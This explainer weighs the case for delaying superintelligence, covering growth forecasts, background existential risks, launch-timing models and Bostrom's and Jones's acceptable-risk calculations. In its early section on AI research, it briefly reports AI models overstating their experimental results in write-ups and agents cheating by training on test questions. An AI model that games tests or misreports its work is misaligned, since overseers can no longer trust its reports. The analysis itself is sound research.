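Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can find new ideas. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the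 Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major advances, although no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

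Inventing a new method is harder. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar result from CRUX, a Princeton project in which researchers graded and rejected papers written by AI agents.

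The gap has been closing fast on some tests. In one that Clark describes in *ImportAI 449*, AI agents had to turn raw language models into useful assistants. Human teams scored 51.1% and the best agent 23.2%, but a leading model had scored only 9.9% in September 2025. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, which is a problem for anyone hoping to leave research to them. In a later test that Clark describes, agents had to design heating experiments to work out the properties of an unknown material. When the simulator they relied on left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

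AI does best where a computer or an expert can check the answer quickly, as with a proof. Most ideas that raise living standards must be tested more slowly, in factories, fields or hospitals. But AI's current weaknesses have little bearing on the stagnation argument, which only requires machines to take over research at some point in the coming decades.

### Growth forecasts from 2% to infinity

Economists who study AI mostly expect less from it than the people who build it do. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to *weak links*, essential tasks that AI can't yet do and that limit everything else. Clinical trials limit drug development in the same way.

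Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives two of Jones's illustrative calculations. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would raise output only modestly. Replacing all cognitive labour, about half of what goes into production, would raise output by 19%.

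Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. In the second, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes once machines take over the last human tasks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds even the second too slow, expecting automation to come earlier. At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have almost no effect in the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a larger effect by changing some of his assumptions.

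| Forecast | Expected growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Less than 0.1 percentage points a year added to productivity growth over ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.7 percentage points a year added over ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computing | 13% a year by 2040, infinite income around 2060 |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 |

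Infinite income is a mathematical result that no real economy could reach, because land, energy and materials would run short first. Acemoglu's lower forecast left out large scientific breakthroughs, though AI has since made some. Jones and Tonetti's slow path assumes that people will keep doing essential tasks for decades, but AI companies are trying to automate those tasks.

### Income and deaths in poor countries

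Growth also saves lives without new cures, because people with more money can afford better food, clean water and medical care. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston showed that life expectancy rises steeply with income in poor countries and much less in rich ones. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated in *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996) that a 10% rise in a developing country's income eventually reduces child mortality by about 2 to 4%. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, most of them in poorer countries. If AI raised incomes there by 10%, it would eventually prevent roughly 100,000 to 200,000 of those deaths a year.

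But poor countries can grow for a long time by adopting what rich ones already use. Jones warns against applying his model to single countries, since Kenya's growth depends on ideas from everywhere. So stagnation in the most advanced countries would do little to stop Kenya catching up. Preston found that most of the rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s came from causes other than higher incomes, such as better public health. Governments could prevent many deaths with vaccines, clean water and treatments that already exist.

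### Does stagnation make AI urgent?

Population decline is slow to begin. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* explains that the large generations already born will keep the population rising for decades as they have children. The AI Futures Project's plan would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, when the population would still be growing under both the UN's projection and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's.

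The world also has much unused talent. Only one or two people in a thousand do research. Jones calculates that if development in China, India and elsewhere multiplied the number of researchers by three to seven, yearly growth could be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher for a century. In the United States, women made up less than 12% of inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could raise growth by as much as 0.3 points.

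Jones describes a point of no return. In his 2022 model, a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate ends up on the empty planet even if it then adopts the best possible policy. But in his main example, society reaches that point only after productivity growth has dropped below 0.1% a year, about a tenth of its recent average. The stagnation argument is therefore a strong reason to build advanced AI eventually, but a much weaker reason to build it in 2030 rather than 2040.

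The best reply is that the slowdown has already begun. The temporary sources of growth are running out long before the population peaks. American research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, and across the OECD the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If research employment kept growing at these lower rates, long-run economic growth would be about a third lower than at the earlier rates. Including China and Russia makes the fall smaller, from 3.2% to 3.0%.

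If ordinary research slows, each year of delay to AI does more harm, but only up to a limit. If AI made medical progress ten times as fast as research does today, a one-year delay would postpone cures by about 11 months, and halving the pace of ordinary research would add only 18 days. If AI made progress only 1.5 times as fast, the same halving would double the postponement from four months to eight. Even if ordinary research stopped altogether, a one-year delay would postpone cures by one year, and the break-even point of 0.8 percentage points is already based on a full year's postponement. Stagnation adds far more to the harm of never building advanced AI, so it is strongest as an argument against a pause that might never end.

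## Would advanced AI protect humanity from other catastrophes?

A delay to AI could also postpone protection against disasters such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence could predict the results of major political decisions, help governments avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Hikers camped below an unstable cliff risk a rockfall every night they stay. This is a *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as they remain in a vulnerable position. If the only way out is an old rope bridge, crossing it is a *transition risk*, which they face once. They can spend a few more days strengthening the bridge, but rocks may fall in the meantime.

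Nuclear war is a state risk, because it could happen in any year that countries keep nuclear arsenals. The risk from launching superintelligence is a transition risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that a year's delay makes humanity safer if it reduces the launch risk by more than it increases other risks.

He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to end every other existential risk. This is a generous assumption, because even with a perfect plan for disarmament, the AI would need the nuclear powers to accept the plan, or the means to force them. If it could remove half of the background risk, a year's delay would lose only half as much protection.

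### The best moment to launch

The researcher Damon Binder turned this trade-off into a simple model in 2021, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own. Binder's only goal is for humanity to survive and reach a safe future, so the model ignores the individual deaths that Bostrom counts. The chance of success is:

Chance of success = e^(−bt) × (1 − P)

Here b is the background risk per year, t is the number of years before launch, and P is the launch risk at that time. The first factor is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well.

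Suppose safety research reduces the launch risk at a proportional rate r. A little more waiting then lowers the launch risk by rP per year. It costs b(1 − P) per year, because an earlier catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

rP = b(1 − P), so P = b / (b + r)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year (r = 10.5%, compounded continuously), the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, that takes 29 years. Humanity's chance of success is 80% if it launches immediately, 92% after ten years and 96% after 29. The ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of background risk but lowers the launch risk by 13 points.

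Launching immediately would be the better choice only if safety research were very unproductive. With a launch risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than 0.08 percentage points.

The model still implies that humanity should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous it remains. At a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is less than 1%, so accepting almost any risk from launching is better than waiting forever. The conclusion holds only if humanity can never make itself safe by other means.

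Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it fears a 1% chance each year that war will destroy it, then by the same formula, launching is in its interest once the launch risk falls to about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore lead that government to launch long before launching was in humanity's interest.

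### How dangerous is the world without superintelligence?

The best-known estimates of background risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range predictions, estimated some of the same risks. The table compares Ord's figures with the superforecasters' median answers, as Hadshar and the institute reported them.

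| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | – |
| Other known human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 2% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
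| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% |

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but this can hardly explain why Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher than the superforecasters'. His estimates excluding AI add up to about 0.09% a year, close to the figure in the example above. The causes that the superforecasters assessed separately add up to only about 0.001% a year. With that lower background risk, the best time to launch would be after 73 years, when the launch risk had fallen to 0.01%, rather than after 29.

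Good evidence exists only for natural risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that natural events have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in a given year, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived. He thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, although one study he cites found that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. He contrasts Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics with the view of two biosecurity researchers, who judged extinction extremely unlikely but could not rule it out.

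More than half of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories. The forum user MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found the estimates for these categories surprisingly high. Ord says each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, but MichaelA thought the true uncertainty might be much greater. It is hard to know whether superintelligence would protect people from dangers that nobody has identified.

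How a question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader cited a survey in which the public's estimates were about a million times lower when given as odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants.

McAleese uses Ord's figures but counts only nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters as state risks. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year. He guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the launch risk by one percentage point. That is over 300 times the yearly state risk, so on these figures delay is clearly safer.

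McAleese treats engineered pandemics and nanotechnology as transition risks, which arrive with new inventions. This gives him an argument for speed, because superintelligence could help humanity through the later transitions if it came first. If it came last, humanity would have to survive the others unaided and then face the risk of launching superintelligence. But hurrying would leave less time for alignment research, so he prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy known as *differential technological development*.

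Engineered pandemics can reasonably count as a state risk too, because the danger recurs every year once many people can make a deadly virus. But even if all of Ord's non-AI risks accumulate at 0.09% a year, McAleese's one-point improvement is still 11 times as large. His case for delay therefore depends mostly on that guess about alignment research, and he expects progress to slow eventually as researchers use up the easier ideas.

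Protection from other catastrophes also adds little to the argument based on the deaths of people now alive. A background risk of 0.1% a year means about 8 million expected deaths a year, compared with 62 million from ordinary causes. Including it raises the break-even point for a one-year delay from about 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. Using the superforecasters' much lower figure leaves the break-even point almost unchanged. Catastrophes short of extinction would add something, since the superforecasters saw a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Background risk matters far more if future generations count, as they do in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste".

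### Is humanity passing through a time of perils?

Binder's example keeps the background risk constant, but that risk could rise for a while and then fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan and others have suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet able to protect itself. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2020) turned this idea into an economic model. Its conclusion, which he explained for general readers in Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, is close to MacAskill's warning about stagnation.

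Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed a new version of the model. They give two reasons why faster growth can make humanity safer. It shortens the time that people spend at each dangerous level of technology, and it makes them rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is:

Yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, with the rest going to safety. The parameters α and β set how strongly A and x affect the risk. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and the share spent on safety stays the same, the risk doubles. But if people keep their old standard of living and put all the new wealth into safety, x halves and so does the risk.

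People do not choose this at first, because extra consumption is still worth a lot to them. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they would lose more in a catastrophe. The risk therefore rises and later falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for inequality.

In the economists' simulation, the annual risk is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years, and leaves humanity with a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips a decade of risk.

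This result depends on several assumptions:

- The value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. Otherwise they never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe eventually happens at any rate of growth.
- Technologies must speed up together. If dangerous ones accelerate while protective ones do not, faster progress can turn an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one.
- Governments must respond to the risk fairly sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider present policy far from the best available.
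- The danger must come mainly from living with a technology, not from inventing it. If each invention carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference to the total, and if doing many experiments at once is more dangerous than doing them in turn, speed makes things worse.

In a new version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and could easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that transition risk can limit that rate, but maintain that some growth is safer than none as long as any state risk exists.

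*AI acceleration* (2025), an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies the earlier version to AI. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, completing them in five years rather than twenty exposes people to danger for less time. This would be true if the danger came from the time spent on each step. But the launch risk comes from taking the last step, and people who hurry towards it have less time to prepare. Faster AI development could also break the assumption that technologies speed up together.

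The model therefore supports economic growth in general better than it supports a rush to superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model does not count against regulating risky technologies, and they distance themselves from Andreessen on this point. According to *AI acceleration*, Aschenbrenner thinks an international race through a period of very rapid AI progress would be extremely risky.

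The model also weakens the case for launching superintelligence regardless of the risk. If humanity has a 65% chance of surviving by growing richer and spending more on safety, then launching superintelligence with an extinction risk above 35% would make humanity less likely to survive than never launching it.

### Weaker AI could make the world more dangerous

Superintelligence might end other threats, but the systems that come before it could make them worse. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, warns that language models could help people learn to engineer and release deadly viruses. Very few people would want to do this, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them will try. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that AI could advance biology faster than people can understand or govern it. For instance, in 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating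 "mirror bacteria". The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in existing life, and the bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that attackers of all kinds were already using AI to some degree. It expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. AI well short of superintelligence can therefore increase harm, though most cyberattacks don't come close to threatening human survival.

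Bostrom expects the danger to grow as AI approaches human level. He mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political instability and a major war between countries competing for AI. Medical benefits would take longer to arrive, so he thinks that if death rates change suddenly at that point, they are more likely to rise than fall. He sees this as a reason not to wait long once such systems exist. Someone who favours caution can use the same forecast to argue against building them yet.

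The two conclusions are compatible because the background risk during a pause depends on when the pause begins. Suppose near-human AI raised that risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year. Over a ten-year pause after its arrival, the total background risk would then be nearly 5% instead of 1%, and in Binder's model the best level of risk at which to launch would rise from 0.9% to about 4.5%. Pausing earlier would avoid much of the extra danger, but it would not remove dangerous models that developers had already released for anyone to download.

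### Do defenders need stronger AI?

Once attackers have capable AI, defenders may need better AI. A system that can find weaknesses in software can help the software's owners fix them before criminals break in, and one that can analyze viruses can help design vaccines. If attackers ignored a pause in AI development, the pause could leave defenders with outdated tools.

Better AI does not automatically favour defenders, though. When a system discovers a flaw in widely used software, an attacker can exploit it at once, whereas defenders must write a fix and install it on millions of machines. AI developers can reduce this problem by giving defenders access to the system first. In biology, even a vaccine designed instantly must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone.

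Many useful defences also need no further advance in AI. Ord recommends genetic sequencing to detect unknown viruses in waste water, along with better air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings. These measures work against many pathogens and are of little help to attackers. But he found British and American spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing, even after Covid.

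If such measures halved the background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, a ten-year delay would add about half a percentage point of risk instead of about one.

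## How much extinction risk would longer and richer lives justify?

Suppose humanity had to choose once between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. The launch could kill everyone, but if it went well, people would live far longer and become far richer. Bostrom calculates how much risk the extra years of life would justify, and Charles Jones adds the value of extra wealth. Their answers range from accepting no risk to accepting near-certain extinction, depending on what people would gain and how much they value it.

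### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation treatments would hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 / 0.0007).

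If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If AI raised the remaining years only from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%. The general rule is to launch if:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly mortality hazard without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%. In the 1,400-year case it would rise only from 97% to 99%, because the extra years alone already put the limit near 100%.

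Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable probability of extinction.

### If later years count for less

Under the rule, a person's thousandth year counts as much as their next one. Bostrom doubts that people think this way. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even though it would leave their expected number of years unchanged.

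He therefore also considers *diminishing utility* in years of life, where utility measures how much good something does a person. Based on studies of how people value different lifespans, he treats the utility of a life as proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling the remaining years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, and a person would take the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining life by at least 2.55. This lowers the 97% limit to 93%.

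A discount rate has a much larger effect. If life is equally good before and after the launch, and ρ is the discount rate, the rule becomes:

x < 1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ)

At Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as this year. Most of the 1,400 years then add almost nothing, and the limit falls to 44%. The table applies his formulas to treatments of different strengths.

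| Average years left after a successful launch | All years count equally | Diminishing utility, no discounting | 1.5% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 26% | 21% | 15% |
| 100 | 60% | 49% | 38% | 27% |
| 200 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 36% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 93% | 61% | 44% |

Both adjustments are open to dispute. In the studies behind the 0.74, people answered questions about ordinary lifespans, so applying the figure to 1,400 years is guesswork. Discounting reflects the way many people make choices today, but someone who lives to 500 will presumably enjoy that year as much as their fiftieth.

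### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) starts with wealth. In his first model, each year that AI runs raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run the AI before switching it off for good. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant.

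American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. Running the AI for another year then raises consumption by 10%, while the 1% risk of losing a life worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the extra year is worthwhile. If δ is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should never switch the AI on. Population size and the discount rate don't affect these results because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

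As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption as people get richer. Society should therefore run the AI until:

v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption c. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the AI runs until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption instead of six.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, known as *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones uses the standard formula:

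u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Jones sets the utility of death to zero and includes a constant, ū, in the utility of being alive so that life is better than death. He measures consumption, c, in multiples of today's American average and chooses ū so that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. If v(c) is that ratio at consumption c, then γ = 2 gives v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% above today's level. With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, and consumption must rise 55-fold for the ratio to reach 10.

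| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption when the AI stops | Years the AI runs | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

These figures are for a yearly risk of 1%. If the risk is 2%, the AI never runs at any of the three levels of risk aversion.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the forum user harsimony (2024), puts people's measured risk aversion at about 1.5. At that value the AI would run for about eight years, with a total extinction risk of 8%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AI takes over the main decisions in a fully automated economy. At realistic levels of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer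 not to develop such AI at all if some of the risk were unavoidable.

Jones's rule also implies that the risk people would accept depends on their income. At γ = 2, an American with average consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone with half as much would accept 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who build AI may also be more willing to gamble than the average person. However, the formula fails for the very poor, because at γ = 2 it assigns a negative value to life on less than about $5,700 a year, which is more than much of the world's population has to spend.

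### Why longer lives count for more than infinite wealth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when AI is launched. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Successful AI raises growth to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. It may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk that society should accept.

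| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds little once γ is above 1, because utility then has a ceiling. At γ = 2, a year of life at today's average consumption has a utility of 6, and a year with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the highest extinction risk they should accept for infinite consumption is one seventh, or 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver roughly half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit falls to 7.1%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk on this work, Jones explains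 that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own.

Log utility has no ceiling, which implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. But the ceiling is questionable too, because new products can raise it, as Trammell has pointed out. A thousand years ago, nobody could buy antibiotics at any price, so unlimited wealth could do less for a person then than it can now.

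Extra years of life have no such ceiling in the model. If AI halved the death rate and left consumption unchanged, the limit would be:

1 − (1% + 0.5%) / (1% + 1%) = 25%

The first 1% in each bracket is the discount rate minus the birth rate, and the second figure is the death rate. This is the same formula as Bostrom's rule with discounting. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because a person who dies of cancer and a person whom AI kills lose the same thing. A lower risk of one can therefore directly offset a higher risk of the other.

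Longer lives avoid diminishing returns only because Jones values every year of life equally at a given level of consumption. If extra years lost value at the rate Bostrom assumes, the 25% limit would fall to about 19%.

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI would lengthen lives. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At γ = 2, a risk of that size is slightly too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but well below the acceptable maximum if AI also doubles life expectancy.

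### Caring more about the distant future

In Jones's second model, people who care more about the future accept less extinction risk only if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. In that case, when he lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, the most risk they would accept in exchange for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%.

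The jump in acceptable risk comes from population growth. Fewer people die each year while births continue at the same rate, so the population grows faster forever. Jones picked a discount rate at which the total value of the future with AI is about eleven times its value without AI. In a more modest version, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population eventually doubles. With no discounting, the highest acceptable extinction risk is then 50%.

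Both results assume that humanity never finds another way to extend life, which is hard to believe over thousands of years. Someone who cares about people in the year 5000 can accept a delay of a few decades in making lives longer.

The limit is also sensitive to how much value a larger population adds. harsimony supposes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is then 52% if every additional person counts equally, but 8% if extra people add less and less value as the population grows. If everyone counts equally, fast enough population growth would push the acceptable risk above 100%, which is meaningless.

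### Growth without AI, and the option of a pause

Jones's first model assumes that the economy grows only while AI is running. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. At close to log utility, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%. In another of his cases, society stops using AI altogether.

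Houlden also considers letting society pause first to make the AI safer. He supposes that AI brings 30% growth with a yearly risk of 1%, and that a six-month pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. At best it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in some other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

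He then lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, a pause was optimal only if safety improved quickly and either risk aversion or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had picked pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some cases where it wasn't before, so the original results understated the case for pausing.

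### Death rates that rise with age

Bostrom and Jones both assume that a person's chance of dying stays the same from year to year. In fact, an adult's chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825.

Jones's model assumes a constant death rate, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200. With realistic death rates, halving the rate at every age gives a 60-year-old the death rate of a 52-year-old and adds only about eight years of life. At a 1% discount rate, someone with 40 years left should accept about a 14% risk of extinction for those eight years, compared with 25% in Jones's model. To double lifespans, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing itself, and no AI-designed treatment has yet been shown to do that.

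Assuming a constant death rate doesn't distort Bostrom's 97% limit, which depends only on the average number of remaining years. With discounting, however, the assumption exaggerates the case for launching. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, so the model overstates how much of the near future people would lose. If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, the limit at a 3% discount rate would be about 28% rather than 44%.

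The size of the medical gain is the most important assumption in either model. If AI only eliminated cancer, adding about three years of life, a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of at most 7%, even without discounting.

### Now or never

Bostrom's test compares launching only with never launching, so a launch can pass even when waiting would be better. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone passes, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life gives 140 expected years, more than the 40 expected without a launch. If waiting a year would halve the risk, the expected years would rise to about 750, even after allowing for the people who would die in the meantime. Bostrom uses other models to choose a launch date.

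The test may also be too pessimistic about how long people would live if advanced AI is never built. If people alive today had a 10% chance of reaching 1,400-year lifespans through ordinary research, the highest extinction risk the test would justify would fall from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 49%.

Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting. He argues that his calculations apply once further delay can no longer reduce the risk. He calls his yearly risk figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and says he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He does not claim that the models settle whether to shut AI down.

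Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies and a disease certain to kill a tenth of humanity as equally bad, because the danger to any one person is the same. His most important concession is that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. After the disease, the surviving nine tenths could still raise children and continue what the dead had begun. The models also don't settle whether it is fair to risk some people's lives so that others can live for centuries.

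In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than average yearly income in the United States. In his main example, the country should spend 15.8% of its income each year for ten years on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. This depends on his guess that half the risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the avoidable risk. In his October 2025 talk, he suggested a much smaller sum, $100 billion, and said it was easy to justify. He also raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety work, because AI companies do not bear the full consequences of the risks they impose on others.

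## How long is it worth waiting for AI to become safer?

Launching superintelligence today may be better than never launching it but worse than waiting. How long it is best to wait depends mainly on how fast safety work lowers the risk of launching and how many people die in the meantime.

### What a delay has to achieve

If superintelligence would prevent every death, delaying it by a year breaks even when the delay lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, or 0.75 using the more exact world population of 8.2 billion.

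The two-month delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's proposal therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk by roughly 0.13 percentage points, and the ten-year postponement in *AI 2040* breaks even at a reduction of about 7.5 points. The postponement would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but not if it cut the risk from 10% to 5%.

Barnett's two examples are far from the break-even point. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, which would save 820 million lives on average and lose 62 million. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, which would save 82 million and lose 620 million. He puts the deaths over that decade at "nearly a billion", which is too high at the present death rate, but the decision is the same with the lower figure.

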